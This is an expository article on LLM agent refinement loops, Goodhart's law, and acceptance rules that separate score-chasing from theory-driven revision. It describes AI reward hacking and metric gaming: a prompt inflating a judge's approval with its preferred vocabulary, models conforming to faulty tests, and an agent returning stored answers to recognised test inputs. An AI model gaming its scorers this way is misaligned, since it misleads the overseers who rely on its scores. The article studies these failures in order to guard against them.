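# Metric optimisation and theory-driven revision in LLM agent refinement loops, and how to tell them apart

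## How a refinement loop works and two ways it can revise

A refinement loop is a procedure for improving a piece of work, called the artifact, by repeated trial. A language model agent, meaning a large language model that can edit files, run programs and read the results, proposes a change to the artifact. A scoring procedure measures the changed version, the loop keeps or drops the change, and the agent proposes another. Researchers run such loops on prompts, computer programs, diagrams of cause and effect, and codebooks, which are the written category definitions that social scientists use to sort texts.

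Automated optimisation of agent systems was still uncommon outside research in 2025. Nie, Daull and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs*, cite a survey by Pan and colleagues in which only 9% of agent systems used any, including simple prompt tuning. They attribute the low figure to design choices that engineers have to make but rarely document.

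Every refinement loop revises against a score that stands in for a quality that is harder to measure. A change may raise the score with or without improving the work. The agent may justify the change with a theory of the subject, but it can still be unclear whether it chose the change because of the theory or because of the score.

### The steps of the loop

Write S for the current artifact, p for a proposed change, S + p for the artifact with that change in place, and M for the score. The basic rule is then:

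keep p if M(S + p) > M(S); otherwise go back to S.

Li (2026), in *Greedy Is a Strong Default*, treats this as a form of hill climbing, a classical search method that accepts only upward steps. The classical version tries random changes. Here a model reads about what went wrong and proposes a change that might fix it. What a change looks like depends on the artifact:

- A codebook. Yi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Thematic Analysis for Clinical Qualitative Data*, had a model merge overlapping codes and add missing ones for up to ten rounds, then took the round with the highest composite of five measures, coverage and redundancy among them.
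- A causal graph. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CauScientist*, let a model add, delete or reverse one arrow at a time, and kept the edit if a statistical measure of fit improved.
- A prompt. In the method of *GEPA* (2025), a model reads records of a system's runs, rewrites an instruction, and keeps the new version as a candidate if the average score on a small batch of tasks goes up.
- A program. Lekavičius, Kömürcü and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from Autoresearch for Solar Panel Segmentation*, gave an agent one training program to edit, and committed an edit only if the resulting image model did better on validation images after an hour of training.

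The causal graph loop has every part in plain view. A causal graph draws an arrow from each cause to its effect. The score that Peng and colleagues use is the Bayesian Information Criterion, or BIC, which for a graph G is

BIC(G) = −2 log L(G) + k(G) ln N,

where L is the likelihood of the data under the graph, k the number of parameters the graph needs, and N the number of data points. Lower is better, so M here is the negative of the BIC. The first term rewards fit. The second charges for every extra arrow, and charges steeply when many arrows point at the same variable.

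The run compares two graphs, one from a standard statistical algorithm and one that the model guesses from the variables' names, and starts from the one with the lower BIC. The model then proposes a single edit. A gate, which is a pass-or-fail check that applies regardless of score, rejects any edit that would create a causal cycle or delete an arrow that does not exist. An edit that passes the gate must also lower the BIC. If an edit fails either check, the program adds it and the reason to a list of errors that the model reads before its next proposal. After a success, the program clears the list because the graph has changed and the errors may no longer apply. The run ends after five BIC failures with no success between them, or after as many steps as the graph has variables.

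Loops differ in the artifact they start from. Nie and colleagues ran an optimiser on two prediction tasks from the data science site Kaggle, starting from either one long function or several short ones. On one task, the best run that started from several functions beat 86.6% of the human leaderboard, compared with 72.7% for the best run that started from one. On the other task, starting from one function worked better, with the best run beating 75.6% of the leaderboard compared with 54.6%.

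The proposal depends on what the agent sees. A diagnostic score is a number or report about the artifact that the agent reads and uses to revise it, and can range from one accuracy figure to a full record of a run. More detail does not always help. When Nie and colleagues had a model write programs that play Atari games, long records gave better programs in four games and single-step records did in the other four. The proposal also depends on what the model knew beforehand. Across Li's four tasks, the first round brought most of the total gain, which weakens the case for crediting the loop itself.

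Acceptance rules can be looser than strict improvement. Simulated annealing, a classical alternative, sometimes accepts a worse version, with probability exp((M(S + p) − M(S))/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls during the run. Li compared it with the strict rule on two tasks and found no benefit. The loop in *TDAD* (2026), which improves a tool for coding agents, keeps changes that leave the score level so that the agent can explore. The strict rule can accept a change whose score rose only by chance. One campaign by Lekavičius and colleagues kept an edit that raised the score by 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they did not estimate how much the score varies between identical runs.

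Memory ranges from a short list of failures to the complete experiment history that the agent in *TDAD* receives. Yi and colleagues log every merge, split and deletion with a justification, so a reader can trace how a theme developed. Stopping rules also vary. Li ends a run after two consecutive rounds without an accepted change, Yi and colleagues stop early once successive codebooks are nearly identical, and Lekavičius and colleagues cap each campaign at 24 experiments.

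A careful loop also has a held-out check, a measure or dataset that the loop does not use, to test whether the gains are real. The best solar panel program from Lekavičius and colleagues scored 0.858 on the validation images used to decide which edits to keep, and 0.836 on test images scored only once, at the end. This separation is easy to lose. Yi and colleagues score each round on a test split that the model does not learn from, but they also use those scores to pick the winning round, so the split is no longer a held-out check on the winner.

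### Proxy, target, and what counts as gaming

The proxy is the score a loop computes, and the target is the quality that score is meant to stand for. In the causal graph loop, the proxy is the BIC and the target is the true set of causes. Peng and colleagues could measure both because they tested on benchmark networks whose arrows are known. On the largest, with 37 variables, the model working alone produced a graph about 62 edge corrections away from the truth. The same model inside the loop, with a standard algorithm supplying a candidate starting graph, came within about 18. Pursuing the proxy served the target well in this test, but few loops outside a benchmark have a known correct answer to confirm that.

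Metric gaming is a change that raises the proxy while leaving the target unchanged or worse. With V for the target, p is gaming if M(S + p) > M(S) while V(S + p) ≤ V(S). Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, makes the same distinction between a proxy reward and an intended one, and gives an example from a production system. A revised prompt raised the rate at which a model acting as judge approved the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, because it included the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's precision in identifying defects, which was the intended target, did not change.

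Gaming, as defined here, does not require an intent to cheat. Wahi points out that an optimiser can exploit a scorer's flaw without understanding it, by keeping whatever scores high. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), an editing model rewrote the grading-rubric clauses on which a panel of AI judges disagreed. Clearer wording is a legitimate aim, but the edits raised only the proxy, agreement among the judges. The target, agreement with human graders, did not improve.

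Gaming also does not require any change to the model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. A loop can store the exploit in the artifact. *COBALT* (2026) reports experiments in which models revised their code in response to faulty test cases that they could not edit. Even recent models often conformed to the faulty tests. The usual protections against tampering, where an agent rewrites the scorer, do not prevent this. Lekavičius and colleagues put the evaluator out of the agent's reach, and *TDAD* makes the evaluation script read-only and verifies it with a checksum. Both protections guarantee that M stays the same, but not that it still tracks V. Measures tend to lose their worth once people optimise for them, a tendency known as Goodhart's law.

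A theory-driven revision is a change that someone makes because a stated account of the subject calls for it, where that account could also have forbidden it. An account that would have allowed any change has not guided this one. By contrast, *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) prints prompts evolved with the *GEPA* method and describes them as "a checklist of don'ts" assembled from the model's past mistakes. Such a list may work very well, but each line is there because of an error the model had been making, and the procedure doesn't require an account of the task that could rule a line out.

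An edit can both raise the score and be theoretically sound. Li had an agent revise a set of rules for classifying breast tumours, accepting revisions only on the basis of validation accuracy. The best run raised test accuracy from 86.0% to 96.5%. The simplest version of the rules reached 95.6% and also matched established pathology, with irregular cell nuclei as the main sign of malignancy. This clinical interpretation was made afterwards and had not been given to the agent. But the model's training data presumably included plenty of pathology, so one cannot tell from the finished rules whether medical knowledge or the accuracy score guided the edits. Li concedes a similar point about memorised settings.

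### An invented example

In this invented example, a research team has a codebook with 12 categories for interviews in which patients explain why they stopped taking a medicine. The team's theory is that patients who decide to stop and patients who fail to keep going do so through different processes and need different help. A refinement loop scores the codebook by averaging its coverage (the share of passages that fit at least one category) and its distinctness (one minus the average overlap between categories). At the start, coverage is 0.76 and distinctness is 0.64, so the average, M, is 0.70.

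Revision A merges three sparse categories (cost, trouble swallowing tablets, advice from relatives) into a general one called "personal circumstances". Coverage rises to 0.82 because the vague label includes passages that previously fitted no category. Distinctness rises to 0.74 because three categories that resembled each other are now one.

Revision B splits the category "missed doses" into "chose to skip" and "forgot or could not". Coverage rises to 0.82 because the new categories include deliberate skipping, while the old definition mentioned only forgetting. Distinctness rises to 0.74 because the old category overlapped with similar categories.

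Both revisions raise M from 0.70 to 0.78, so the rule M(S + p) > M(S) accepts whichever is proposed first. The two parts of the score also change identically, so they don't distinguish the revisions. But A leaves a clinic less able to decide what help to offer, because it puts a patient who weighed the price and chose to stop in the same category as one who physically could not swallow the tablets. The theory rules out that merger and requires the split in B. The agent's stated reasons would be weak evidence of how it chose a revision, because a model can write a theoretical justification for either one. Telling metric optimisation from theory-driven revision takes a further test, such as changing the score while keeping the theory fixed and checking whether the revisions follow the score or the theory.

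Real loops come close to this. Two of the solar panel campaigns reached the same validation score, 0.858, through different sequences of retained edits. *TaxCE* (Mukku, Nanda and Pyati, 2026) builds taxonomies of customer feedback with a loop that measures overlap and coverage much as the invented one does. It counts a piece of feedback as covered if its numerical representation is close enough to that of at least one topic. It also deliberately creates catch-all topics, such as "general product dislike", to keep vague complaints out of specific headings. That seems reasonable for a company routing complaints, so whether a vague category counts as gaming depends on what the taxonomy is for.

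### Proposed counterweights, and the evidence about them

A priority ordering ranks the criteria so that doing well on a lower one cannot make up for failing a higher one. In the invented case, ranking the theory's distinction above coverage would stop revision A. Mukku and colleagues use a milder version, in which all three of their measures must reach a threshold and the loop repairs distinctness first, then specificity, then coverage. Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026), in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, doubt that research goals can always be ranked this way, because the goals "may resist any single stable ordering".

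Theory-based revision rules accept a change only if the theory justifies it. Pita (2026), in *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?*, proposes splitting a concept into yes-or-no questions, fitting a weight to each, and having a researcher rewrite the questions until the theory can justify every weight. Pita rejects a term that the theory can't justify, even if it improves agreement with human coders.

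In human critique, a person looks at the score and decides whether to make an edit. In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li (2026) audited a 12-category codebook of political violence in Pakistan. In one category, the model found only 46% of the cases. They read a sample of its errors, saw that near-identical reports had different reference labels, and left the definition unchanged, although rewording it might have raised the score.

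Evidence on whether any of this works comes in several forms, which support conclusions of different strengths. Formal argument can establish what must happen under stated assumptions, but not how often real loops meet them. Wahi, for example, derives an upper limit on how far a proxy can diverge from the intended reward, but runs no new experiments on language models.

Controlled experiments can show whether a component has any effect by running the loop with and without it. *The Little Scientist* (2026) describes an agent that searched for DNA-analysis algorithms by stating and testing hypotheses. About 17 of roughly 64 iterations brought improvements, which the researchers at first took as a sign of hypothesis-driven reasoning. They then sampled one-shot attempts from the same model, with no hypotheses or memory, and found the same rate of improvement and the same ceiling. *Experts Rise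 Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) similarly tests human critique by comparing a codebook that a model revised alone with versions containing entries that experts had validated. Such results hold for the tasks and models tested and may not generalise to others.

Reports from working systems show that a failure or a safeguard occurs under real conditions, as with the prompt that came to include its judge's vocabulary, but they seldom isolate a cause. Engineering accounts like *TDAD* have the same limitation. In *TDAD*, the share of software problems solved rose from 12% to 60% over 15 iterations, but test gates, rollback and a locked scorer were all used together, so the gain cannot be attributed to any one of them.

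Case studies give the most detail on how theory and expertise enter a particular instrument. In *LLM-Assisted Stance Detection in Scientific Discourse* (2026), experts defined seven bands of commitment to scientific realism and the linguistic cues allowed in each, and an automated optimiser then tuned the prompt. This kind of study can show that such a division of labour is workable for one codebook in one field, but it is harder to know how far a particular revision carries over. When Tai and Li wrote a clarification to suit one language model, it raised that model's score on the category it addressed by 0.044 and lowered another model's by 0.029.

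## Why selection on a score drifts, and what a priority ordering can guarantee

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. This observation, now called Goodhart's law, does not specify a mechanism, and a refinement loop can go wrong through several. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms.

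Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. A score is the target plus some error, so choosing the highest score also favours a large positive error. A loop that tries twenty wordings of a codebook on the same fifty passages and keeps the best will tend to keep one that happens to suit those passages. Manheim and Garrabrant think this variant is unavoidable, since any inexact measure is enough to produce it.

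Extremal Goodhart happens when selection pushes the artifact outside the range where anyone has checked that the score tracks quality. Among codebooks that cover 60% to 80% of passages, those with higher coverage may well have better categories. But a codebook that covers 99% has probably acquired a catch-all category, and at that point higher coverage no longer indicates better categories.

In causal Goodhart, an action changes the score without acting through the target. One example is the prompt that picked up its judge's preferred vocabulary. Those words may have been a fair sign of good analysis when they were a by-product of it, but they stopped being evidence of it once an instruction supplied them.

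Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own goal. For example, an operator might reward a coding agent for passing tests, and the agent might write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers. Manheim and Garrabrant compare such cases to the (possibly apocryphal) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras.

Selection alone produces regressional and extremal failures, so they would occur even if the agent proposed changes at random. Causal and adversarial failures require something that acts on the system, and a language model that reads its own score report is well placed to do so.

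### The best of fifteen

In the regressional case, let V be the target, E an independent error and M = V + E the proxy. If V and E are both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, M has variance 2. A model makes 15 independent attempts and the loop keeps the one with the highest M. The largest of 15 standard normal values is 1.736 on average, so the expected M of the kept attempt is 1.736 × √2, or about 2.45.

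The expected target for a given proxy is

E[V | M] = M × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E)).

Here the fraction is one half, so the winner's expected target is about 1.23. Raising the error variance to 4 makes the winner look better, because its expected proxy rises to 1.736 × √5, or 3.88, but the fraction falls to one fifth and the expected target drops to 0.78. Choosing on V directly would give an expected target of 1.74.

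Selection still helps in both cases, since an average attempt has a target of 0. It becomes a problem when a loop keeps selecting after the real improvements have run out. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) analyses this case for a loop that draws several rewrites each round, scores them on fresh test items and keeps the best one if it appears to beat the current version.

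As an invented example, suppose the agent makes four proposals a round, each truly 1 point worse than the current version, and the measured differences have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 3 points. The probability that at least one proposal looks like an improvement is 1 − Φ(1/3)⁴ ≈ 0.84, where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. The artifact therefore loses an average of 0.84 points a round, or about 17 points in twenty rounds, while every accepted edit is logged as a gain. Testing on a hundred times as many items would cut the standard deviation to 0.3 points and the probability of a false acceptance to about 0.2% per round.

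Most loops reuse one test set, so, as *PACE* (2026) points out, an agent makes all its comparisons against the same noise. A version that was accepted by luck keeps its inflated score, and later candidates have to beat that score. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in, and it may cause a loop to stall on a lucky version instead of getting worse.

### One broken candidate

The harm from selecting on a score depends on how the score's error is distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that with independent normal errors, the correlation between proxy and target among the top candidates goes to zero, but extremely slowly. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call the normal case benign because the target keeps rising even as that correlation falls.

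They also drop the assumption that error and target are independent. If the target has variance a, the error has variance b, and their covariance is c, then at high scores each extra point of proxy adds roughly (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) points of target. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the ratio is −0.25. In this case the worst revisions tend to have their scores inflated the most, and the effect is strong enough that a higher score means a lower expected target.

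Errors with thick tails, where extreme values are less rare than under a normal distribution, are dangerous even without such covariance. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the target's, proxy and target become negatively correlated among the top scorers. As a rough safe limit in such conditions, they suggest keeping at least the top √(ρ⁻² − 1) of candidates, where ρ is the overall correlation between proxy and target. A correlation of 0.99 permits selecting the top 14%. Taking the best of 15 keeps roughly the top 7%, which would need a correlation of about 0.998.

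A single kind of broken candidate is enough to produce a thick tail. In the earlier case with unit variances, each attempt might have a 2% chance of being broken in a way that the scorer scores very highly, such as a crash that it logs as a perfect run. If broken attempts have a proxy of 10 and a target of −3, one of them is selected whenever any appear in n draws, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

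| Draws | Chance that a broken attempt wins | Expected target of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 0.26 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.46 |
| 15 | 26% | 0.12 |
| 39 | 55% | −0.94 |

Up to about five draws, the search finds better honest attempts faster than it finds broken ones. After that, more draws make the expected result worse, and with enough of them the search will almost certainly select a broken attempt.

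A broken candidate can be selected without an extreme score, as long as its score is the highest. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. Two are common, with true quality of 0.9 and 0.6 and proxy scores of 0.62 and 0.48, respectively. The third appears 2% of the time and has a quality of 0.4 and a proxy score of 0.64. Across ordinary outputs the proxy correlates positively with quality, so it would pass a routine validation check. But choosing the highest-scoring of 100 draws would select the flawed output 87% of the time.

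Measured cases look similar. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reports that the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models at a cost-benefit ratio of 4 for wrong solutions that pass the tests. In one image-classification setting of *Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search* (2026), the most exhaustive search had the highest average selection score but the lowest average real result.

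### Qualities that the score leaves out

The scores discussed so far measure the whole target inaccurately, but many scores leave part of it out. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines when maximising such a partial score does harm, using Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's 2020 model. In the model, a state of the world is a list of features, each with a lowest possible value. True utility can depend on all the features, while the proxy depends on only some. Increasing any feature uses more of a limited resource.

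In this model, a state that maximises the proxy has every unscored feature at its minimum. If an unscored feature were above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free some budget without changing the proxy. Using that budget on a scored feature would raise the proxy, so the proxy could not have been at its maximum.

That does not yet establish harm, since the unscored features might not matter much. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition called Compactness, which requires that, for any level of utility, the feasible states at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Neth objects that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it implies that utility falls only if the unscored features can go low enough, and their lowest possible values may be harmless. It is too strong because it excludes every utility function that has a worst possible value, although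 proxies can plainly fail in those cases too.

Neth proposes two replacement conditions. Minimal Balance holds if every best feasible state has at least one unscored feature above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then misses the best state. Actual Balance, the stronger condition, holds if some unscored feature starts above its minimum and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Maximising the proxy then leads to a state worse than the starting one.

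Neth's example has two features, x and y, true utility x + y, and the budget 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best state within the budget has both features at about 3.32 and utility 6.64. Maximising a proxy that counts only x leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, so true utility is 4.25. That is a fall from 6 if the starting state is (3, 3) but a rise from 4 if it is (2, 2), so a poor starting point can gain even from a bad proxy. In both cases utility ends about 2.4 below the best state's, and by Neth's reckoning it would be worth sacrificing up to that much utility to measure and maximise true utility instead.

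In a codebook loop, coverage and distinctness would be scored features, and usefulness to a clinic would be unscored. The budget could be the number of categories that human coders can keep in mind. A first draft is rarely at the limit of that budget, so early rounds may improve all three features at once. Neth's theorem describes where maximisation ends up, but not how quickly it gets there, so a loop of ten rounds could stop while it is still improving the codebook. Neth considers stopping as soon as true utility falls, but that requires a way to detect the fall.

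Economists reached a related result by thinking about employees. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when a job has several parts and pay depends on the measurable ones, effort moves to those parts. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, restate this for AI agents. Let wᵢ be the true importance of quality i, rᵢ the weight the evaluation gives it, and λ, between 0 and 1, the degree to which the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. The agent acts as if quality i had the weight

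λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation covers it, and (1 − λ)wᵢ if it does not.

In a simple example, two qualities matter equally but only one is scored, w and r equal 1, and each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. Total quality is highest when effort is split equally. With λ = 0.5, the agent spends 80% of its effort on the scored quality, and total quality is about 5% below the maximum. With λ = 0.9, it spends 99%, and total quality is about 23% below the maximum. As λ approaches 1, effort on the unscored quality approaches zero, which is the end result in Neth's model.

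Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking is a structural outcome that engineers can't patch away. But their proof compares the agent's allocation of effort with an ideal one, and an agent that falls short of the ideal may still be improving the work. Showing that a loop makes its artifact worse also requires something like Actual Balance.

### Four acceptance rules on the same candidates

A designer who knows which quality matters most can score it and give it priority in the acceptance rule. Suppose the team with the codebook on stopping medication adds a measure of theory fit, defined as the share of test passages for which a coder who sees only the assigned category can tell whether the patient decided to stop or failed to keep going. The loop now has three candidates, invented for illustration.

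| Codebook | Theory fit | Coverage | Equal-weight sum | Harmonic mean | Theory fit at least 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.675 | 0.563 | No |
| Balanced | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.650 | 0.646 | Yes |
| Narrow | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.510 | 0.424 | Yes |

The broad codebook wins on the weighted sum because its coverage makes up for losing the distinction the team cares about. A theory weight above 0.54 would make the balanced codebook win, but coverage could still make up for lost theory fit, at a different rate. With weight w on theory fit, a coverage gain of dw/(1 − w) offsets a fall of d in theory fit. At w = 0.9, a fall of 0.05 in theory fit needs a coverage gain of 0.45.

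The balanced codebook scores highest on the harmonic mean of theory fit T and coverage C, 2TC/(T + C), which is low whenever either value is low. With T at 0.40, the broad codebook can't catch up, because its harmonic mean cannot exceed 0.57 even at full coverage. But a codebook with T at 0.50 and C at 0.95 would score 0.655 and beat the balanced one, so a large enough gain in coverage can still make up for a loss of theory fit.

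Strict lexicographic order ranks codebooks by theory fit and uses coverage only to break ties. The narrow codebook therefore beats the balanced one because its theory fit is 0.02 higher, even though it has half the coverage. On a hundred test passages, a 0.02 gap in theory fit is a difference of two passages.

A gate followed by a score rejects any codebook with theory fit below 0.60, then selects the one with the highest coverage from the rest. Here it selects the balanced codebook, which is a sensible choice, but only because 0.60 was a sensible threshold. A threshold of 0.71 would have selected the narrow codebook, and one of 0.35 the broad one.

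What looks like a single criterion can also be a weighted sum. Accuracy is an average over many test items, and *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) points out that an edit can raise the average while breaking items that the current version solves. An edit that repairs eleven items and breaks ten counts as progress. *SAGE* accepts an edit only if repairs outweigh breakages after a penalty on breakages, the difference passes a significance test, and the share of solved items that the edit breaks stays under a cap. With no extra penalty, five repairs against three breakages would fail the significance test, and eight against none would pass.

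### What an ordering guarantees

Write c₁ for the top criterion and c₂ for the lower one. Strict lexicographic order accepts a new version S′ in place of S only if

c₁(S′) > c₁(S), or c₁(S′) = c₁(S) and c₂(S′) > c₂(S).

Suppose S′ is worse on the top criterion, so that c₁(S′) < c₁(S). Both alternatives are then false, so the edit is rejected however high c₂(S′) is. Each accepted edit therefore leaves c₁ the same or higher, and the final version is at least as good on c₁ as the starting version, however long the loop runs. The proof is the same with more than two criteria, because two versions are compared on the highest-ranked criterion on which they differ.

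A gate that accepts S′ only when c₁(S′) ≥ g guarantees instead that every accepted version scores at least g on the top criterion, regardless of its scores on the lower ones. With a gate of 0.60, theory fit can fall from 0.90 to 0.61, which a strict ordering would forbid, but it can't move from 0.20 to 0.21, which a strict ordering would accept.

A large enough weight on the top criterion can reproduce a priority ordering if that criterion changes in fixed steps. When the top criterion is pass or fail and coverage runs from 0 to 1, any weight above one half is enough. If the top criterion is instead theory fit, scored as a share of 20 passages, its smallest step is 0.05 and the weight must exceed 20/21, or about 0.952. If the top criterion varies continuously, no weight is large enough.

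All these proofs concern measured values, which can differ from the true ones. *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) bounds this error for loops that check each category of task separately. The error of any one estimate is at most √(ln(2Km/δ)/(2n)), with K categories, m versions under comparison, n fresh test items per category and a failure probability of δ. For two categories, two versions, a hundred items per category and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.16. A loop that keeps a category within 0.02 of its measured starting level can then guarantee only that the true level stays within 0.34, because both measurements can be off by 0.16. A guarantee for a whole run needs a wider margin still. With ten thousand items per category, the bound falls to 0.016. This worst-case bound is pessimistic, but a gate that uses a hundred items per category still guarantees far less than its threshold suggests.

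The agent must also not see the items used in the gate. Hamm and Zhang tell it only whether the loop accepted a change, because it could use a detailed gate report as another diagnostic score to revise against.

### Where the guarantee runs out

The top criterion, theory fit, is also a proxy, so selecting on it has the same problems as selecting on any other score. As defined above, it depends on one set of passages and one coder's judgement, and an agent could raise it by adding the words "decided" and "failed" to every category name. A strict ordering makes this worse because the loop maximises the top criterion before considering any other.

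A gate applies less pressure than selection on a score, since a version only has to pass it. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, recommends using metrics as minimum standards for this reason, but also warns that a limit tends to become a target. He cites the example of airlines that scheduled crews as close to the legal limit on working hours as they could after a regulation introduced one.

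Neth's model predicts the same of a gate. A gate on an unscored feature raises that feature's lowest permitted value, and maximising the score pushes the feature down to that value. In the example with budget 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, a gate of y ≥ 3 leads to x ≈ 3.58, y = 3 and a utility of 6.58, which is almost the best possible. A gate of y ≥ 1 leads to a utility of 5.17. A well-placed gate can therefore recover nearly all the loss from a partial score, if somebody can measure y and knows roughly where the best state lies. Unscored features without a gate still fall to their minimum.

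A strict ordering also uses its lower criteria only to break ties. If the top criterion varies continuously, two versions almost never tie, so the lower criteria almost never affect the choice. The narrow codebook won this way, on a difference well within measurement error.

The obvious repair is a tolerance: treat two versions as tied on theory fit if they differ by less than, say, 0.03, and let coverage decide. But tolerances can create cycles. Take three codebooks:

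- P has theory fit 0.70 and coverage 0.60.
- Q has theory fit 0.72 and coverage 0.50.
- R has theory fit 0.74 and coverage 0.40.

Q and R tie on theory fit, and Q has better coverage, so Q replaces R. P replaces Q for the same reason. But R beats P by 0.04 on theory fit, which exceeds the tolerance, so R replaces P. A loop that proposes these codebooks in turn can cycle forever and log an improvement every time. The psychologist Amos Tversky showed in 1969 that some people's choices between gambles cycle in the same way, because they ignore small differences in probability that add up to large ones.

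Fixed bands avoid the cycle. If every theory fit from 0.70 up to 0.75 counts as equal, P, Q and R all tie and P wins on coverage. But the band edges are arbitrary, so 0.749 and 0.751 count as different even though 0.701 and 0.749 count as equal. Hamm and Zhang instead require each accepted edit to raise the average score by more than the measurement error. The true average then rises with every accepted edit, so the loop cannot return to a version it has replaced. Rules that only compare versions in pairs, such as a majority vote across criteria or a model acting as judge, can cycle even when every measurement is exact.

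A tolerance measured from the last accepted version fails more slowly, because small losses add up. If a loop lets theory fit drop by up to 0.02 per edit whenever the average score improves, theory fit could fall from 0.70 to 0.50 over ten accepted edits without failing a single check. If each of those edits also raises coverage by 0.04, the average of the two scores rises steadily by 0.01 per edit, for a total gain of 0.10.

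Hamm and Zhang prove the general result that if each edit may lower a category's score by up to η, and measurement is exact, k accepted edits can lower it by kη. Only the gain in average score required of each edit limits k, so a category can lose most of its range if that required gain is small. The cap on broken items in *SAGE* applies to each edit relative to the current version, so Hamm and Zhang's analysis implies that it does not limit the total loss over a run.

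Drug regulators call this problem bio-creep. A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new treatment is at most slightly worse than the standard one. *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) describes how a slightly inferior treatment can become the comparison for the next trial, and how this can repeat in later trials. *A victim of its own progress*, on trials of migraine drugs, recommends basing the permitted margin at least partly on the older drug's original results against placebo.

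The equivalent for a refinement loop is a floor that never moves down. Hamm and Zhang analyse two such floors. A start anchor compares every candidate with the first version, and a record anchor compares it with the best level the category has reached so far. Either one limits the total loss to the tolerance plus twice the estimation error, however many edits the loop accepts. With exact measurement and a tolerance of 0.02, theory fit that began at 0.70 could never drop below 0.68.

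Firm floors reject good changes as well as bad ones. In *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026), a loop for credit decisions with a tolerance of 0.005 rejected the exactly correct repair 24 times, and doubling the tolerance fixed this. A record anchor is also biased upward, like the best of fifteen, because a record is the highest of several noisy measurements. If fifteen accepted versions are equally good on a category and each measurement has a standard deviation of 0.03, the record will be about 0.05 above their true score. With a tolerance of 0.02, an equally good new version would pass only about one time in seven.

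## Tests that separate a theoretical revision from a fit to the score

Philosophers of science studied this problem long before theory revision was automated. When a theory fails a test, a scientist can nearly always make it fit the conflicting data by adding an assumption. A repair that only removes the conflict is ad hoc. Karl Popper argued in 1934 that a repair is acceptable only if it makes the theory easier to refute, so that the new version rules out more possible observations than the old one.

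In the 1840s Uranus was straying from the path that astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory. Urbain Le Verrier assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on it and calculated where that planet had to be. In 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position. Mercury's orbit also differed from the calculations, and Le Verrier later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain it, but nobody ever found one. Astronomers could test both proposals by searching for the planet, but no observation could have refuted an assumption that something undetectable was shifting Uranus by exactly the observed amount.

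In 1970 Imre Lakatos extended the idea from single theories to research programmes. A programme has a core of assumptions that scientists protect and a belt of assumptions that they revise when predictions fail. A revision is progressive if it predicts something new and observation then confirms the prediction. It is degenerating if it only accounts for known anomalies.

Kitajima (2025), in *Bell Meets General Philosophers of Science*, applies this to a current dispute in physics. Experiments on entangled particles find correlations that purely local influences could not produce if the choice of measurements is statistically independent of the particles' hidden properties. Superdeterminism rejects that independence and so keeps a local explanation. The physicists behind two superdeterministic models concede that the models give no new predictions. Kitajima judges that superdeterminism is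 currently doing worse than its rival, but proposes that it could become progressive if it were revised to allow a partial and measurable dependence. A verdict of degeneration therefore applies to a programme's record so far, and a later revision can overturn it. The same is true of a verdict based on an agent's first few edits.

### Prediction and accommodation

Lakatos's criterion depends on what counts as new. John Worrall's answer, use-novelty, is that a fact is new for a theory if nobody used it to build the theory, even if scientists had known it for decades. The usual example is the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which Le Verrier reported in 1859. Einstein's general relativity accounted for it in 1915 without any adjustable quantity that he could have set to match. If a scientist uses a dataset to set the value of such a quantity, the same dataset cannot also test that value.

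In a refinement loop, every diagnostic score that the agent has read counts as a used fact. An old archive of interviews can still count as new evidence if neither the loop nor the model's original training used it, although it is hard to check what the training used.

Accommodation means building a theory to fit data already in hand. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, trace its weakness to overfitting, which means fitting the noise in a dataset along with the pattern. For example, a curve with ten adjustable coefficients can pass exactly through any ten points with different horizontal positions, but it will usually miss an eleventh. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation is defective only when it fails to guard against overfitting. A successful prediction is then valuable partly as a sign that the theorist did not overfit,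 although critics dispute one step of that argument. Peter Lipton had a related worry that a theorist who already knows the answer may distort the theory to reach it.

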